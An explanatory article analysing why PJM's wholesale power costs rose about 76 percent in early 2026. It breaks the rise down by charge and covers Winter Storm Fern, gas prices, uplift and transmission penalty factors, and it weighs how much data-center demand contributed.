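# Why wholesale power prices in PJM rose 76 percent in early 2026, and the part data centers played

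## What did the May 2026 report say, and what does a "wholesale power price" include?

On 14 May 2026 the independent monitor of PJM Interconnection, the largest power market in the United States, reported that wholesale electricity there cost an average of $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first three months of the year. That was 75.5 percent more than the average of $77.78 in the same months of 2025. Wholesale electricity is the power that utilities and other suppliers buy in bulk and resell to homes and businesses. PJM's grid serves more than 67 million people, so the announcement drew national coverage. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence. The monitor's claim about them concerned only one part of the cost, but some of the coverage attributed the whole rise to them.

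Monitoring Analytics made the announcement in a press release, *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), supported by a longer quarterly report. PJM's members could see both averages three weeks earlier, on 22 April, in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), a set of slides with a table itemizing the cost.

### PJM, the monitor and FERC

PJM directs the high-voltage grid across all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., from New Jersey west to Illinois and south to North Carolina. It also plans new power lines and runs the markets where companies buy and sell power, but it owns no power plants or lines itself. The sellers are mainly companies with power plants, and the buyers are mainly utilities and retail suppliers. Traders both buy and sell. At the end of 2025, PJM had 1,111 members and 184,202 megawatts of installed generating capacity,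 according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power markets and must approve PJM's market rules. Federal law requires wholesale power prices to be "just and reasonable". Regulators traditionally met that standard by basing prices on each utility's costs. In PJM, FERC relies on competition instead, and treats a competitive price as just and reasonable. FERC's orders therefore require a market monitor to check that prices are competitive.

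PJM's monitor is Monitoring Analytics, a private firm led by Joseph Bowring that dates from 2008. The firm's *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) says it is independent of PJM's managers, its board and the companies that trade in its markets. The firm answers to FERC, and the board only administers its contract. The staff review the offers that power plants submit, look for sellers with the power to push up prices, check PJM's own conduct against the rules and propose changes to those rules. They cannot fine anyone or order a change. They refer violations to FERC, which has the enforcement powers. PJM can reject an offer that breaks its rules.

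The monitor and PJM disagree publicly. In November 2026, Howland (2026) reported in the trade publication Utility Dive that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates opposed PJM's plan to hold its next capacity auction in December (*PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). PJM (2026) told its members in April that the monitor, Monitoring Analytics, is now solely responsible for calculating and publishing the cost figure, so there is no current PJM version to compare with the $136.53.

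### What a buyer pays for

A megawatt is a rate of energy flow, enough to run a thousand one-kilowatt heaters. Running them for an hour uses one megawatt-hour, which is an amount of energy.

Suppose a small utility needs 100 megawatts for one hour (the prices here are made up). A distant plant has plenty of power to sell at $45 per megawatt-hour, but the line into the utility's town can carry only 60 megawatts. The other 40 have to come from a plant in town that charges $95. PJM sets the energy price at each place, called the locational marginal price, by the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour there. That cost is $95 in the town because the line is full, so the utility pays $95 for all 100 megawatt-hours, or $9,500. The plant in town receives $3,800 for its 40 megawatt-hours. One more megawatt-hour at the distant plant's end of the line would cost only $45, so that plant receives $2,700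 for its 60, and the remaining $3,000 of the utility's payment goes to neither plant.

That $3,000 is congestion revenue. The industry calls a line congested when it has reached its limit. Congestion revenue across PJM was $2.02 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $503.3 million a year earlier. PJM returns part of it to customers through credits. Monitoring Analytics put the returned share at 55.3 percent for the ten months from June 2025, and argues that customers should get all of it.

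PJM sometimes needs a plant to start up or stay on when the energy price is too low to cover the plant's costs. It pays the plant the difference, called uplift, and recovers the money through charges on market participants. Those charges came to $979.8 million in the quarter, about double the figure for early 2025.

The utility also pays for capacity, a promise that a power plant or other resource will be available when the grid needs it. A plant earns this money even when it is not running. Transmission charges pay for the high-voltage lines, and smaller charges make up the rest of the bill. The utility's 100 megawatt-hours would have cost $13,653 at the actual averages for the first quarter of 2026, which Monitoring Analytics gave in the April slides.

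| Charge | What it pays for | Average per megawatt-hour | Bill for 100 megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The electricity itself, plus uplift, less congestion credits | $97.56 | $9,756 |
| Transmission | The high-voltage lines | $18.80 | $1,880 |
| Capacity | Promises to be available | $17.78 | $1,778 |
| Ancillary services | Reserves, fine balancing of the grid, restarting it after a blackout | $1.73 | $173 |
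| Administration | Mostly PJM's own running costs | $0.66 | $66 |
| Total | | $136.53 | $13,653 |

PJM buys capacity for a whole delivery year, which runs from June to May. To calculate the capacity part of the wholesale price, the monitor divides the cost by the number of megawatt-hours people use. Capacity market charges were about $1.35 billion in both January and March 2026, but they rose from $16.94 per megawatt-hour in January to $20.94 in March only because customers used less power in March, when the weather was milder.

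### The total cost and the energy price

The $136.53 figure is more than 50 percent higher than the price of electricity itself. That energy price averaged $87.57 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up $35.37, or 67.8 percent, from $52.20 a year earlier. It is an average of real-time prices that gives more weight to hours of heavy use.

It differs from the $97.56 in the table mostly because utilities buy nearly all their power a day ahead, and those purchases cost $95.06 for each megawatt-hour that customers used. The table's energy line adds uplift and some smaller items to that cost and subtracts congestion credits. On either measure, energy had become much more expensive and accounted for most of the rise in the total cost.

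### Why the energy market passed and the capacity auctions failed

The release's headline uses the word "competitive" even though the release reports a 75.5 percent increase. The monitor considers a market competitive if sellers charge roughly what it costs them to produce one more megawatt-hour, even when that cost is high. For a gas or coal plant, most of that cost is fuel, so if the price of gas doubles, a competitive energy price will rise too.

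The energy market passed that test. Monitoring Analytics found that the plants setting the price in early 2026 had, on average, run at or close to their costs. But it attributed $3.56 of the $35.37 rise in the energy price to market power, the ability of some sellers to charge more than a competitive market would allow. The firm's annual report also found a problem with the market's structure. On 95.3 percent of days in 2025, the day-ahead market failed a test of whether buyers could do without a few large sellers. The passing result depends heavily on how sellers behaved, and rules helped by limiting their offers where full transmission lines leave a local area with few suppliers.

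By contrast, Bowring said the results of the capacity auctions for the delivery years 2025/2026, 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 were not competitive, "primarily as a result of forecast demand for data centers". The auctions depend on forecasts because PJM normally holds them before the year they cover.

In the annual report, the monitor also criticizes other aspects of the capacity market. Nearly every capacity auction since 2007 has failed the monitor's test for dominant sellers. The monitor faults PJM's method of estimating how far the grid can count on each plant, especially in winter. Its main complaint, though, is about data centers. An economist could accept every number in the report and still dispute the label "not competitive" here, because strong demand pushes up prices in competitive markets too. The monitor answers that connecting very large new users without enough capacity to serve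 them reliably is a regulatory decision, and that other customers should not have to pay for its consequences.

### What the monitor blamed on data centers, and what the headlines did with it

In its annual report, published in March 2026, Monitoring Analytics called data center growth "the primary reason for recent and expected capacity market conditions", including tight supply and high prices. The May release mentions data centers once, in Bowring's remark about the auctions. The release also breaks down the rise in the energy price, listing fuel, transmission limits, market power, emissions costs, scarcity and emergency measures, but not data centers.

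Data centers may still have contributed to the energy price, because higher demand can require running more expensive plants. Large data centers will raise energy and transmission costs in the future, according to the annual report, but the release gives no estimate of their effect on the energy price in early 2026.

News coverage attributed more of the increase to data centers than the report did. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed the jump to "rampant demand from data centers". Marshall's article for E&E News, an energy and environment news service, was headlined *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026). Both applied a finding about capacity to the total cost, most of which is energy. Bloomberg's headline also called a wholesale cost a "power bill". The same article includes an estimate from ComEd, the largest electric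 utility in Illinois, that a capacity auction would add $2 to $3 a month to its average residential bill, far less than a 76 percent increase. MyChesCo, a local outlet, was more careful. Its *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* listed electrification and thinner reserves alongside artificial intelligence as sources of pressure.

Bloomberg reported that data center load in the last two capacity auctions had raised customers' bills by $13.8 billion, and Marshall put the increase at $13 billion. The figure comes from the monitor and covers the auctions for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028. Customers would not start paying for 2026/2027 until June 2026, so none of the $13.8 billion was in the first-quarter cost that the articles were explaining. The capacity charges for January to March came from the 2025/2026 auction.

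Marshall followed the $136.53 total directly with the monitor's warning that the price impacts "have been very large and are not reversible." Nearly the same sentence appears in the annual report, in a paragraph on the capacity auctions and their shortfalls.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), slides from 27 July, gives a total cost of $114.50 per megawatt-hour for the first half of the year and estimates that it would have been $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity charges, a difference of 9.7 percent of the total. This estimate excludes any effect data centers may have had on energy prices, and according to the slides, data centers did not cause all of the rise in capacity costs. A month later, Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*, gave Utility Dive readers a very different impression from the May headlines.

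PJM defended the prices in May. Its spokesperson, Jeff Shields, told Marshall that they accurately reflected "tightening supply and demand" and that PJM's markets were working as they should. He acknowledged the cost to consumers and pointed to extended caps on capacity prices, new transmission projects and changes in the market rules.

This is close to the monitor's view of the energy market, but the monitor had rejected the same argument about the capacity market in a June 2025 report, which the American Public Power Association quoted. The monitor said it was "misleading" to present the capacity results as simply a reflection of supply and demand, because ordinary growth in electricity use had not produced them. Both sides accept that supply is tight, but they disagree about whether an auction price that rose on forecasts of data center demand is a sign of the market working.

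## How much of the increase came from energy, capacity and transmission?

Energy accounted for about 73 percent of the $58.75 increase in the total cost of wholesale power, capacity for about 24 percent, and transmission for less than 2 percent. These shares come from the April slides, in which Monitoring Analytics lists every charge for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, by subtracting each 2025 charge from its 2026 equivalent.

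| Charge, per megawatt-hour | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Increase | Percent change | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $54.67 | $97.56 | $42.89 | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| Capacity | $3.57 | $17.78 | $14.21 | 398.1% | 24.2% |
| Transmission | $17.86 | $18.80 | $0.94 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Ancillary services | $1.02 | $1.73 | $0.71 | 69.0% | 1.2% |
| Administration | $0.66 | $0.66 | $0.00 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
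| Total | $77.78 | $136.53 | $58.75 | 75.5% | 100% |

Data centers caused less than a quarter of the total increase through the capacity auctions, even if they were responsible for the entire rise in capacity costs. If they caused a larger share, it was mostly by raising energy costs, which rose most in January, when a severe winter storm hit.

### Why the 398 percent rise added less than the 78.5 percent rise

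Capacity cost five times as much as a year earlier, but it rose from only $3.57. Energy cost $54.67 in early 2025, about 15 times as much as capacity, so a 10 percent rise in energy costs would have added $5.47, more than the entire capacity charge at that time.

Capacity made up 4.6 percent of the total wholesale price in early 2025, so its 398 percent rise raised the total by about 18 percent. Energy made up 70.3 percent, so its 78.5 percent rise raised the total by about 55 percent. If energy costs had stayed at their early 2025 level and everything else had changed as it did, the total would have risen by 20 percent. If capacity costs had stayed level instead, the total would have risen by 57 percent.

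The 398 percent figure also depends on an unusually low starting point. *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (David Gardiner and Associates, 2026), prepared for the consumer advocates of the PJM states, compiles the monitor's figures back to 2001. Capacity cost more than $10 per megawatt-hour in 11 of the 13 years from 2009 to 2021, then fell to $4.71 in 2023 and $3.65 in 2024. The $17.78 of early 2026 is 52 percent higher than the $11.70 of 2021. It is also higher than in any full year since 2001, the highest of which was $14.18 in 2010. But these figures are not adjusted for inflation, and consumer prices have risen by roughly half since 2010, so capacity cost more that year in real terms.

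### What changed inside each charge

Nearly all of the increase in the energy line came from power that utilities bought a day ahead, which rose from $53.00 to $95.06. Uplift added another $2.34, but customers received $2.83 more in credits for congestion and line losses.

The capacity market charge rose by $14.90, slightly more than the capacity line as a whole. The difference comes from a small item for plants that stay open past their planned retirement because the grid needs them. That item went from a charge of 13 cents in early 2025 to a credit of 56 cents in early 2026.

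Transmission remained the second-largest charge but barely changed. The basic charge for using the lines rose by $1.13, while a separate charge for grid upgrades fell by 18 cents. Transmission costs have risen much more over a longer period, from $9.86 in 2016 to $18.77 in 2025, an increase of 90 percent, according to David Gardiner and Associates.

Almost all of the 71-cent rise in ancillary services came from regulation, a service in which plants and batteries make small, rapid changes in output to balance supply and demand. Its cost had already jumped from 29 cents in September 2025 to $1.01 in October. In February, Monitoring Analytics (2026) told PJM's members that it was investigating whether a flaw in how PJM selects plants for regulation was adding to the price.

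### January compared with February and March

Monthly costs varied widely within the quarter. Wholesale power cost $192.63 per megawatt-hour in January 2026, more than double the $92.97 of January 2025. By March the cost had fallen to $84.85. The table below uses the April slides for 2025 and for January to March 2026, to match the $136.53 quarterly average. For April to July 2026, it uses slides that Monitoring Analytics presented on 19 August.

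| Month | Total cost, 2025 | Total cost, 2026 | Increase | Part from energy | Part from capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $92.97 | $192.63 | $99.66 | $85.11 | $12.57 |
| February | $70.82 | $120.17 | $49.35 | $34.29 | $13.51 |
| March | $65.84 | $84.85 | $19.01 | $0.73 | $16.98 |
| April | $70.57 | $91.42 | $20.85 | $0.93 | $18.32 |
| May | $61.78 | $91.71 | $29.93 | $10.92 | $17.97 |
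| June | $87.68 | $91.84 | $4.16 | –$0.02 | $2.10 |
| July | $95.74 | $124.30 | $28.56 | $24.53 | $1.79 |

Energy accounted for 73 percent of the increase over the quarter as a whole. In March, however, energy cost almost the same as a year earlier, and capacity made up nearly 90 percent of that month's increase.

Leaving January out gives a rough idea of how much that one month matters. Monitoring Analytics does not publish an average for February and March together, but the April slides contain the dollars and the load (the amount of electricity customers used) needed to calculate one:

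- In 2025, the two months cost $4.67 billion and $4.08 billion, and customers used 127.9 million megawatt-hours. That is about $68 per megawatt-hour.
- In 2026, they cost $8.34 billion and $5.46 billion, and customers used 133.7 million megawatt-hours. That is about $103 per megawatt-hour.

By this calculation, the cost rose by about 51 percent in February and March, compared with 75.5 percent for the full quarter. Energy accounts for about 52 percent of that smaller increase and capacity for about 44 percent. The increase is therefore still large without January, the most extreme month, and capacity accounts for a much larger share of it than of the full-quarter increase. The 51 percent figure isn't an estimate of the increase in a mild quarter, since energy in February still cost 71 percent more than a year earlier.

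### How the cost moved before and after the quarter

The capacity charge rose from $4.16 in May 2025 to $18.12 in June, when the 2025/2026 delivery year began, and did not go up in January 2026. In October 2025, energy was about $25 cheaper than in January 2025, but the total was slightly higher, at $93.86, largely because capacity cost almost $20 more. From August to December 2025, the monthly total ranged from $75 to $94.

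Because of when that jump happened, year-over-year comparisons for January to May 2026 set the new capacity price against the old one, which added between $12 and $19 to the increase each month. From June onward, both years include the higher price. The June total was therefore only 4.7 percent above the year before, even though it was about the same as in April and May.

The total rose back to $124.30 in July. The month was hot, and energy accounted for 86 percent of the increase over July 2025. Monitoring Analytics puts the average for the first seven months of 2026 at $116.53, up 46.5 percent from $79.57. Energy accounted for about 65 percent of that increase and capacity for about 30 percent.

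The monitor revised earlier months slightly in later slides. By August, it had lowered the January 2026 figure from $192.63 to $191.00, mostly because customers' congestion credits were larger than the April slides showed. It had also lowered February to $119.77 and raised March to $85.12. The revised quarterly average is about $135.90 instead of $136.53, which changes nothing important. Revisions to recent months can be larger. Monitoring Analytics put the June cost at $89.19 in July and at $91.84 in August.

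### The total bill and the growth in electricity use

The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose from $16.09 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $29.11 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of 80.9 percent. Power for January alone cost $15.31 billion, almost as much as for the entire first quarter of 2025.

The bill grew slightly faster than the cost per megawatt-hour because customers used 3.1 percent more electricity than a year earlier. At 2025 costs, the extra electricity would have added about $0.5 billion to the bill. The other $12.5 billion or so of the increase came from the higher cost of each megawatt-hour.

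Growing demand could account for more than $0.5 billion of the increase, because even a little extra demand can raise the price of everyone's power when supply is tight. Capacity charges depended even less on how much electricity people used that winter, because PJM had set them in an auction based on a forecast. The 3.1 percent figure also covers all customers and reflects the weather, so it is a poor measure of data centers' contribution.

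### How the quarter compares with earlier years

The early 2025 average of $77.78, the starting point for the increase, was already 40 percent higher than the $55.52 that Monitoring Analytics reports for all of 2024. The full-year average for 2025 was $82.67, so costs had risen by almost half from 2024 even before the January 2026 storm.

The most expensive recent year before that was 2022. David Gardiner and Associates put its average total at $98.99, of which $73.09 was energy and $9.00 was capacity. The total for the first quarter of 2026 was 38 percent higher, although comparing a winter quarter with a full year exaggerates the difference. The average for the first seven months of 2026, which includes a mild spring, was still 18 percent higher than in 2022.

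The firm's table has an even higher total for 2014, $108.53, but this looks like an error. The total includes an energy cost of $89.36, while the monitor's average energy price for that year was $53.14. In every other year the two energy figures are within about $7 of each other.

The polar vortex of January 2014 sent prices very high for a short time, but the annual average mostly hides the spike. The median energy price that year was only $36.20, far below the average, because a small number of hours were extremely expensive. The 2022 average likewise obscures the effect of Winter Storm Elliott, which struck in late December. Annual figures therefore can't show whether early 2026 was worse than the worst weeks of those years. The average energy price in early 2026 was $87.57, higher than in any full year since 1998. The previous record was $80.14, in 2022.

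Energy costs have also fallen quickly after past peaks. They fell from $73.09 in 2022 to $30.23 in 2023, and the total fell with them, to $53.11. In early 2026, energy costs fell even further in two months, from $157.01 in January to $40.39 in March. Capacity costs respond much more slowly because the auction sets the price for a full delivery year, so a mild month doesn't lower it.

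## Why did energy prices rise so sharply in January and February 2026?

Energy prices rose mainly because of ten days of severe cold, when gas became extremely expensive and the power lines into the eastern part of PJM's grid reached their limits. The real-time price averaged $116 per megawatt-hour in January, up from $63 a year earlier, according to PJM's February *Markets Report* (2026). PJM's March *Markets Report* (2026) gives an average of $93 for February, up from $49. By March the gap had nearly closed, with an average of $46 compared with PJM's figure of $42 for March 2025.

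The cold came with Winter Storm Fern, a snow and ice storm. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026) presents the monitor's analysis of the period from 24 January to 2 February. Over those ten days, customers used an average of 125,573 megawatts, and the real-time price averaged $290 per megawatt-hour. At those averages, the electricity was worth about $8.7 billion. That was close to half the value of all the energy customers used in the quarter, but only 14 percent of the amount. Over the other 80 days the price averaged roughly $54, barely above the $52.20 of early 2025.

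That comparison slightly understates how high 2026 prices were relative to 2025, because the 2025 average also includes a cold spell. Prices also stayed high after the storm. They averaged about $75 over the rest of February, which was colder than usual, by a similar calculation.

### How the last plant sets the price

PJM runs the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them.

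Suppose a small grid has a 500-megawatt nuclear plant that costs $10 per megawatt-hour to run, a 400-megawatt gas plant that costs $40 and a 200-megawatt oil plant that costs $250 (all made-up numbers). If customers need 850 megawatts, the gas plant is the most expensive plant running, so it sets the price, and customers pay $40 per megawatt-hour for all their power. If they need 950, PJM has to start the oil plant, and the price of all the power rises to $250, including the nuclear plant's, although its costs haven't changed. A 12 percent increase in demand raises the hourly bill from $34,000 to $237,500.

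The price can also jump with no change in demand if the last plant's fuel becomes more expensive. Demand and fuel prices both rose during the storm, so their effects are hard to separate.

The monitor breaks down the price by splitting the last plant's offer into fuel, emissions costs and markup, and adding the amounts that come from PJM's own pricing rules. The table compares the breakdown in Monitoring Analytics' May release with the one the company showed PJM's members in August, which covers January to June.

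| Part of the energy price | Increase, Jan–Mar | Share | Increase, Jan–Jun | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and consumables | $14.92 | 42.2% | $7.26 | 34.9% |
| Transmission penalty factors | $9.73 | 27.5% | $9.43 | 45.3% |
| Market power | $3.56 | 10.1% | $1.82 | 8.8% |
| Emissions costs | $1.26 | 3.6% | $1.06 | 5.1% |
| Scarcity | $0.85 | 2.4% | –$1.24 | –6.0% |
| Everything else | $5.05 | 14.3% | $2.46 | 11.8% |
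| Total | $35.37 | 100% | $20.79 | 100% |

Much of "everything else" over the six months came from lines that PJM manages jointly with neighboring grids. Scarcity, the extra amount that PJM adds to prices when it runs short of reserve power, contributed very little. PJM used shortage pricing in 81 five-minute intervals between January and March, less than seven hours in all.

### Winter Storm Fern

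The storm crossed PJM's territory between 23 and 26 January and left more than 10 inches of snow in parts of the Ohio Valley and the Mid-Atlantic. The cold lasted longer than the snow, but temperatures were not unusually low. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) gives the lowest average temperature across its territory as 6°F, compared with 5°F in January 2025 and 4°F during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

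Average demand over the ten days was 5.6 percent higher than in any other ten-day period in PJM's history, summer included, because demand stayed high for so long. The hourly peak of 140,049 megawatts, on the morning of 29 January, was below the winter record of about 144,000 from a year earlier.

Many power plants broke down. PJM's preliminary count of outages for 23 to 31 January was 24,273 megawatts, or 13.26 percent of its generating capacity. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *‘Real Questions About Winter Performance’ as Cold Triggers Power Plant Outages* (2026) reports that outages on Sunday 25 January equaled about 16 percent of afternoon demand, and attributes them to gas plants that struggled to stay online.

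Equipment failures were a much bigger problem than fuel, according to Romero Luna. They took out as much as 18,000 megawatts, while fuel problems took out about 1,600 at the storm's peak. Both figures were lower than during Elliott, when they were 28,000 and 9,500. Romero Luna attributes the drop in fuel outages to PJM scheduling plants well ahead of severe cold, which it has done since Elliott.

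PJM took several other emergency steps:

- It asked oil-fired turbines with 32 hours of fuel or less to hold back, so that they would have oil left for the worst hours. About 90 units, with 5,000 megawatts between them, did so from 25 to 27 January.
- It obtained an order from the US Department of Energy that let plants run beyond the limits in their environmental permits. The order covered 255 units, of which 39 actually went over. The department later clarified that emissions and running hours under the emergency orders would not count toward permit limits, as PJM's *MC Legal Report* (2026) records.
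- It called on customers around Baltimore, Washington and in Virginia who had agreed to cut their use on request. They did so on the afternoon of 25 January because the lines into the area were overloaded.

PJM says it had enough generation throughout to serve its customers, keep reserves and export power. On 24 January it sold up to 3,000 megawatts of emergency energy to MISO, the grid operator to its west. This fits the small scarcity figure in the monitor's breakdown. PJM had enough power overall, but much of it was expensive or not where it was needed.

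### What plants paid for gas

Gas plants supplied 43 percent of PJM's electricity during the ten days. A plant needs about 8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas to make a megawatt-hour, by the monitor's figure, so the gas for one megawatt-hour costs $40 when gas is $5 per MMBtu and $800 when it is $100.

Gas passed $100 at northeastern trading points on 27 January, and PJM reported prices approaching $300 in New York and New England. Micek (2026) reported for S&P Global that power for that day traded at $1,300 per megawatt-hour at PJM's western trading hub. Gas was more expensive than oil for most of the event, which reversed the usual order in which plants run. Oil plants produced nearly six times their average output for 2025, and coal plants produced 74 percent more than theirs.

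Homes needed gas for heating at the same time as power plants needed it for electricity, and pipeline companies enforced strict limits on how much a customer could take each hour. PJM had warned of record demand for both gas and electricity on the same days. Frozen wells were not the main reason prices rose, since gas production in the Appalachian region fell by only about 5 percent, compared with 30 percent during Winter Storm Elliott.

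After the storm, the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, asked companies with gas plants for records of the gas they had bought from 24 to 31 January, including when they bought it and at what price. Eighty-six companies responded. They had bought 84.8 million MMBtu and resold 4.2 million, which left enough to generate more than 50,000 megawatts around the clock.

Companies bought 24.1 percent of that gas before the event, 68.7 percent the day before they needed it, and 6.1 percent on the day itself, so about three-quarters of the fuel was exposed to the storm's prices. Plants with cheaper gas from earlier deals would not have lowered the energy price as long as the last plant needed to meet demand was paying the storm price.

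The timing of gas trading made things worse, because traders sell most weekend gas as a package covering several days. Packages made up between 72 and 79 percent of the next-day purchases for 24 to 26 January. Because of this, PJM had to tell many plants by 9 a.m. on Friday to be ready for the peak it expected on Tuesday morning.

### Why uplift doubled

On 22 January, PJM forecast a record peak of 147,347 megawatts for Tuesday the 27th. Allowing for wind, the day was 6°F warmer than forecast, and many schools and offices stayed closed. Demand reached only about 136,400 megawatts. By then PJM had committed plants to run on very expensive gas, and the energy price was too low to cover their costs.

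Uplift was $203.1 million on 27 January alone and $805 million over the ten days. The total for the quarter was $979.8 million, up from $470.7 million in the first quarter of 2025. About 99 percent of the storm's uplift through 1 February went to plants that mainly burn gas.

The payments were also concentrated. Fifty-one units in ComEd's territory in northern Illinois received $247 million, and ten units elsewhere received $272 million. During the storm, Illinois had plenty of wind power that could not reach the east because the transmission lines were full, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association reported prices below zero in Illinois. A gas plant that PJM ordered to run there would have recovered very little of its fuel cost from the energy price, which probably explains much of the Illinois total.

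The early scheduling led Monongahela Power, a utility owned by FirstEnergy, to complain to FERC that PJM may have broken its own rules. The utility wants $145 million back. PJM has asked FERC to dismiss the complaint, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’*.

PJM and the monitor disagree about what large uplift payments mean. PJM (2025) argues that they can signal that market prices leave out actions needed to keep the grid reliable, and it wants prices to reflect more of those actions. Romero Luna estimated what this could have cost during Fern. If a new reserve charge had raised the energy price by $200, uplift would have fallen by about $0.3 billion, but customers would have paid $5.9 billion more for energy. The estimate is crude because it assumes that the energy price would rise dollar for dollar with the reserve price, and Romero Luna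 asks PJM to run a proper simulation. The added energy cost is much larger than the uplift savings because every plant receives the higher energy price, while uplift goes only to the plants that need it.

### How a transmission penalty factor works

Transmission penalty factors added $9.73 to the average energy price in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. They apply when PJM's software cannot keep a line within its limit.

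Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts from West, which has plenty of power at $50, to East, which has 450 megawatts of local plants at $300. (These numbers are also made up, apart from the penalty.) If East needs 1,420 megawatts, the line brings 1,000 and local plants make the other 420. The last plant needed to meet East's demand is a local one, so the price there is $300.

If East needs 1,480 megawatts, the local plants run at full output and the line still has to carry 1,030, which is 30 over its limit. No plant can reduce that flow, so no plant's cost can set the price. The software instead uses a fixed amount called the penalty factor, normally $2,000. East's price becomes $50 plus $2,000, or $2,050, for every megawatt-hour its customers use. The software also uses the penalty factor when a plant could relieve the line, but only at a cost above that amount (PJM, 2018).

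The purpose is similar to that of shortage pricing. Generators and customers can see from a very high price that power in East is worth a great deal, and they may supply more or use less in response.

On 25 January, many of PJM's lines were in the same position as East. Baltimore, Washington and Virginia needed large amounts of power from the west, partly because PJM was saving the oil that nearby plants would have burned. In the hour around noon, 14 of the 18 lines and other transmission limits affecting prices were at the $2,000 penalty. Maintenance also contributed, because work that the owners could not interrupt pushed a nearby transformer at Bedington, West Virginia, to its limit.

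Congestion revenue quadrupled to $2.02 billion as the penalties rose, because a penalty factor can raise the price difference between the two ends of a full line from $250 to $2,000. Ten lines and other facilities accounted for 87 percent of all congestion in January, and ten accounted for 92 percent in February.

### Did PJM set off the penalties wrongly?

The monitor says that PJM often applies the penalty factor to lines that have not reached their real limits. Operators lower a line's limit in the software, typically by 5 percent, and the penalty takes effect when the flow exceeds the lowered limit.

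In the example, a 5 percent cut would lower the line's limit in the software to 950 megawatts. When East needs 1,420 megawatts, its local plants can make 450, so the line has to carry 970. That is 30 megawatts below what the line can actually carry, but 20 above the software's limit. East's price rises from $300 to $2,050, and its customers' bill for the hour rises from $426,000 to about $2.9 million.

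Monitoring Analytics counts one violation for each market interval in which a line exceeds the limit in the software. On 500-kilovolt lines, which carry power over long distances, violations rose from 1,865 in the first half of 2025 to 8,920 in the first half of 2026, mostly during Fern. PJM had lowered the limit in 95 percent of those cases. Penalties on lines this large affect prices over a wide area. The monitor says PJM applies penalty factors "incorrectly about 94 percent of the time" when they are based on lowered limits, and that PJM should stop lowering limits without detailed supporting analysis.

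In August 2025, PJM responded to the same charge from the monitor about 2024 prices. It said that its operators do not change a line's rating, which the line's owner provides. They do leave a margin, which PJM called necessary for reliability because power plants respond late to instructions, wind and solar output shifts quickly, and reliability standards give operators limited time to bring a line back under control. PJM also rejected the monitor's estimate of the price effect because the monitor had not rerun the dispatch software. Even a rerun, PJM said, would miss how plants would have responded to different instructions.

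Given PJM's second point, customers would not have saved the full $9.73 if PJM had left the limits alone. Some lines really were full, and in other cases an expensive local plant would have set the price instead, as the $300 plant does in the example.

The first point is less convincing as a defense of the price. It gives operators a good reason to keep a margin, but it doesn't show that using part of that margin should cost $2,000 per megawatt-hour. PJM's day-ahead software already uses separate penalties for operations and pricing, normally $30,000 to decide which plants run and $2,000 to set prices, according to Monitoring Analytics. On 27 January, PJM (2026) cut the $30,000 penalty to $2,000 for a list of lines because the software was having difficulty finding valid solutions. FERC has also intervened before, approving a temporary halt to the penalties on Virginia's Northern Neck peninsula,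 where line work was causing "unjust" rates, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Pause of PJM Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor in Virginia*.

Fuel's contribution to the energy price increase was half as large in the six-month breakdown as in the first-quarter one, because gas prices came back down. The contribution from penalty factors hardly changed, so it must have been about as large from April to June as from January to March. Penalty factors were therefore the largest cause of the increase over the first half of the year. They accounted for $5.97 billion of the real-time cost of energy in those six months, up from $2.10 billion a year earlier.

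### What did data centers add to the energy price?

The monitor's dollar figures for data centers cover capacity but not energy (Utility Dive, 2026), so the evidence on data centers' effect on energy prices is indirect.

Data centers run day and night, so they should raise demand by a larger percentage at night and on weekends than on weekday afternoons. January appears to fit this pattern. Between 1 January and 2 February, average use in PJM's off-peak hours rose by 4.7 percent from a year earlier, while use in peak hours fell by 0.4 percent. Off-peak power also cost more than peak power in January ($127.59 against $102.73), which had not happened in any month of 2025.

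But off-peak hours include weekends, and the storm arrived on a Saturday, while the worst cold of January 2025 fell between Monday and Wednesday. That difference in timing alone would have shifted a lot of heating demand into off-peak hours. The figures for January to July are less sensitive to a single storm, and they show a weaker version of the same pattern, with off-peak use rising by 2.6 percent and peak use by 1.7 percent. This is consistent with growth in data centers but doesn't prove it.

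In explaining why it had forecast a record for 27 January, PJM attributed about 2,000 megawatts to growth in demand since the previous January, from data centers and all other sources. That was less than 2 percent of the day's load. Supplying all of it from gas plants would have taken about 3.5 percent of the gas that the surveyed companies bought for the 27th. An extra 2,000 megawatts can still be costly when the remaining plants are burning $100 gas. Each dollar this demand added to the average price would have cost customers about $30 million over the ten days.

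Data center demand could have raised prices more where transmission lines were already full. Northern Virginia has a dense cluster of data centers known as Data Center Alley, and the overloaded lines on 25 January were carrying power into Virginia. In the two-node example, 60 extra megawatts of demand in East raised the price from $300 to $2,050. If data centers had a large effect on energy prices in the first quarter, it was most likely by adding demand where lines were full. The monitor's penalty factor figure would then include some of their effect, mixed with the effects of heating demand, line maintenance and PJM's lowered limits.

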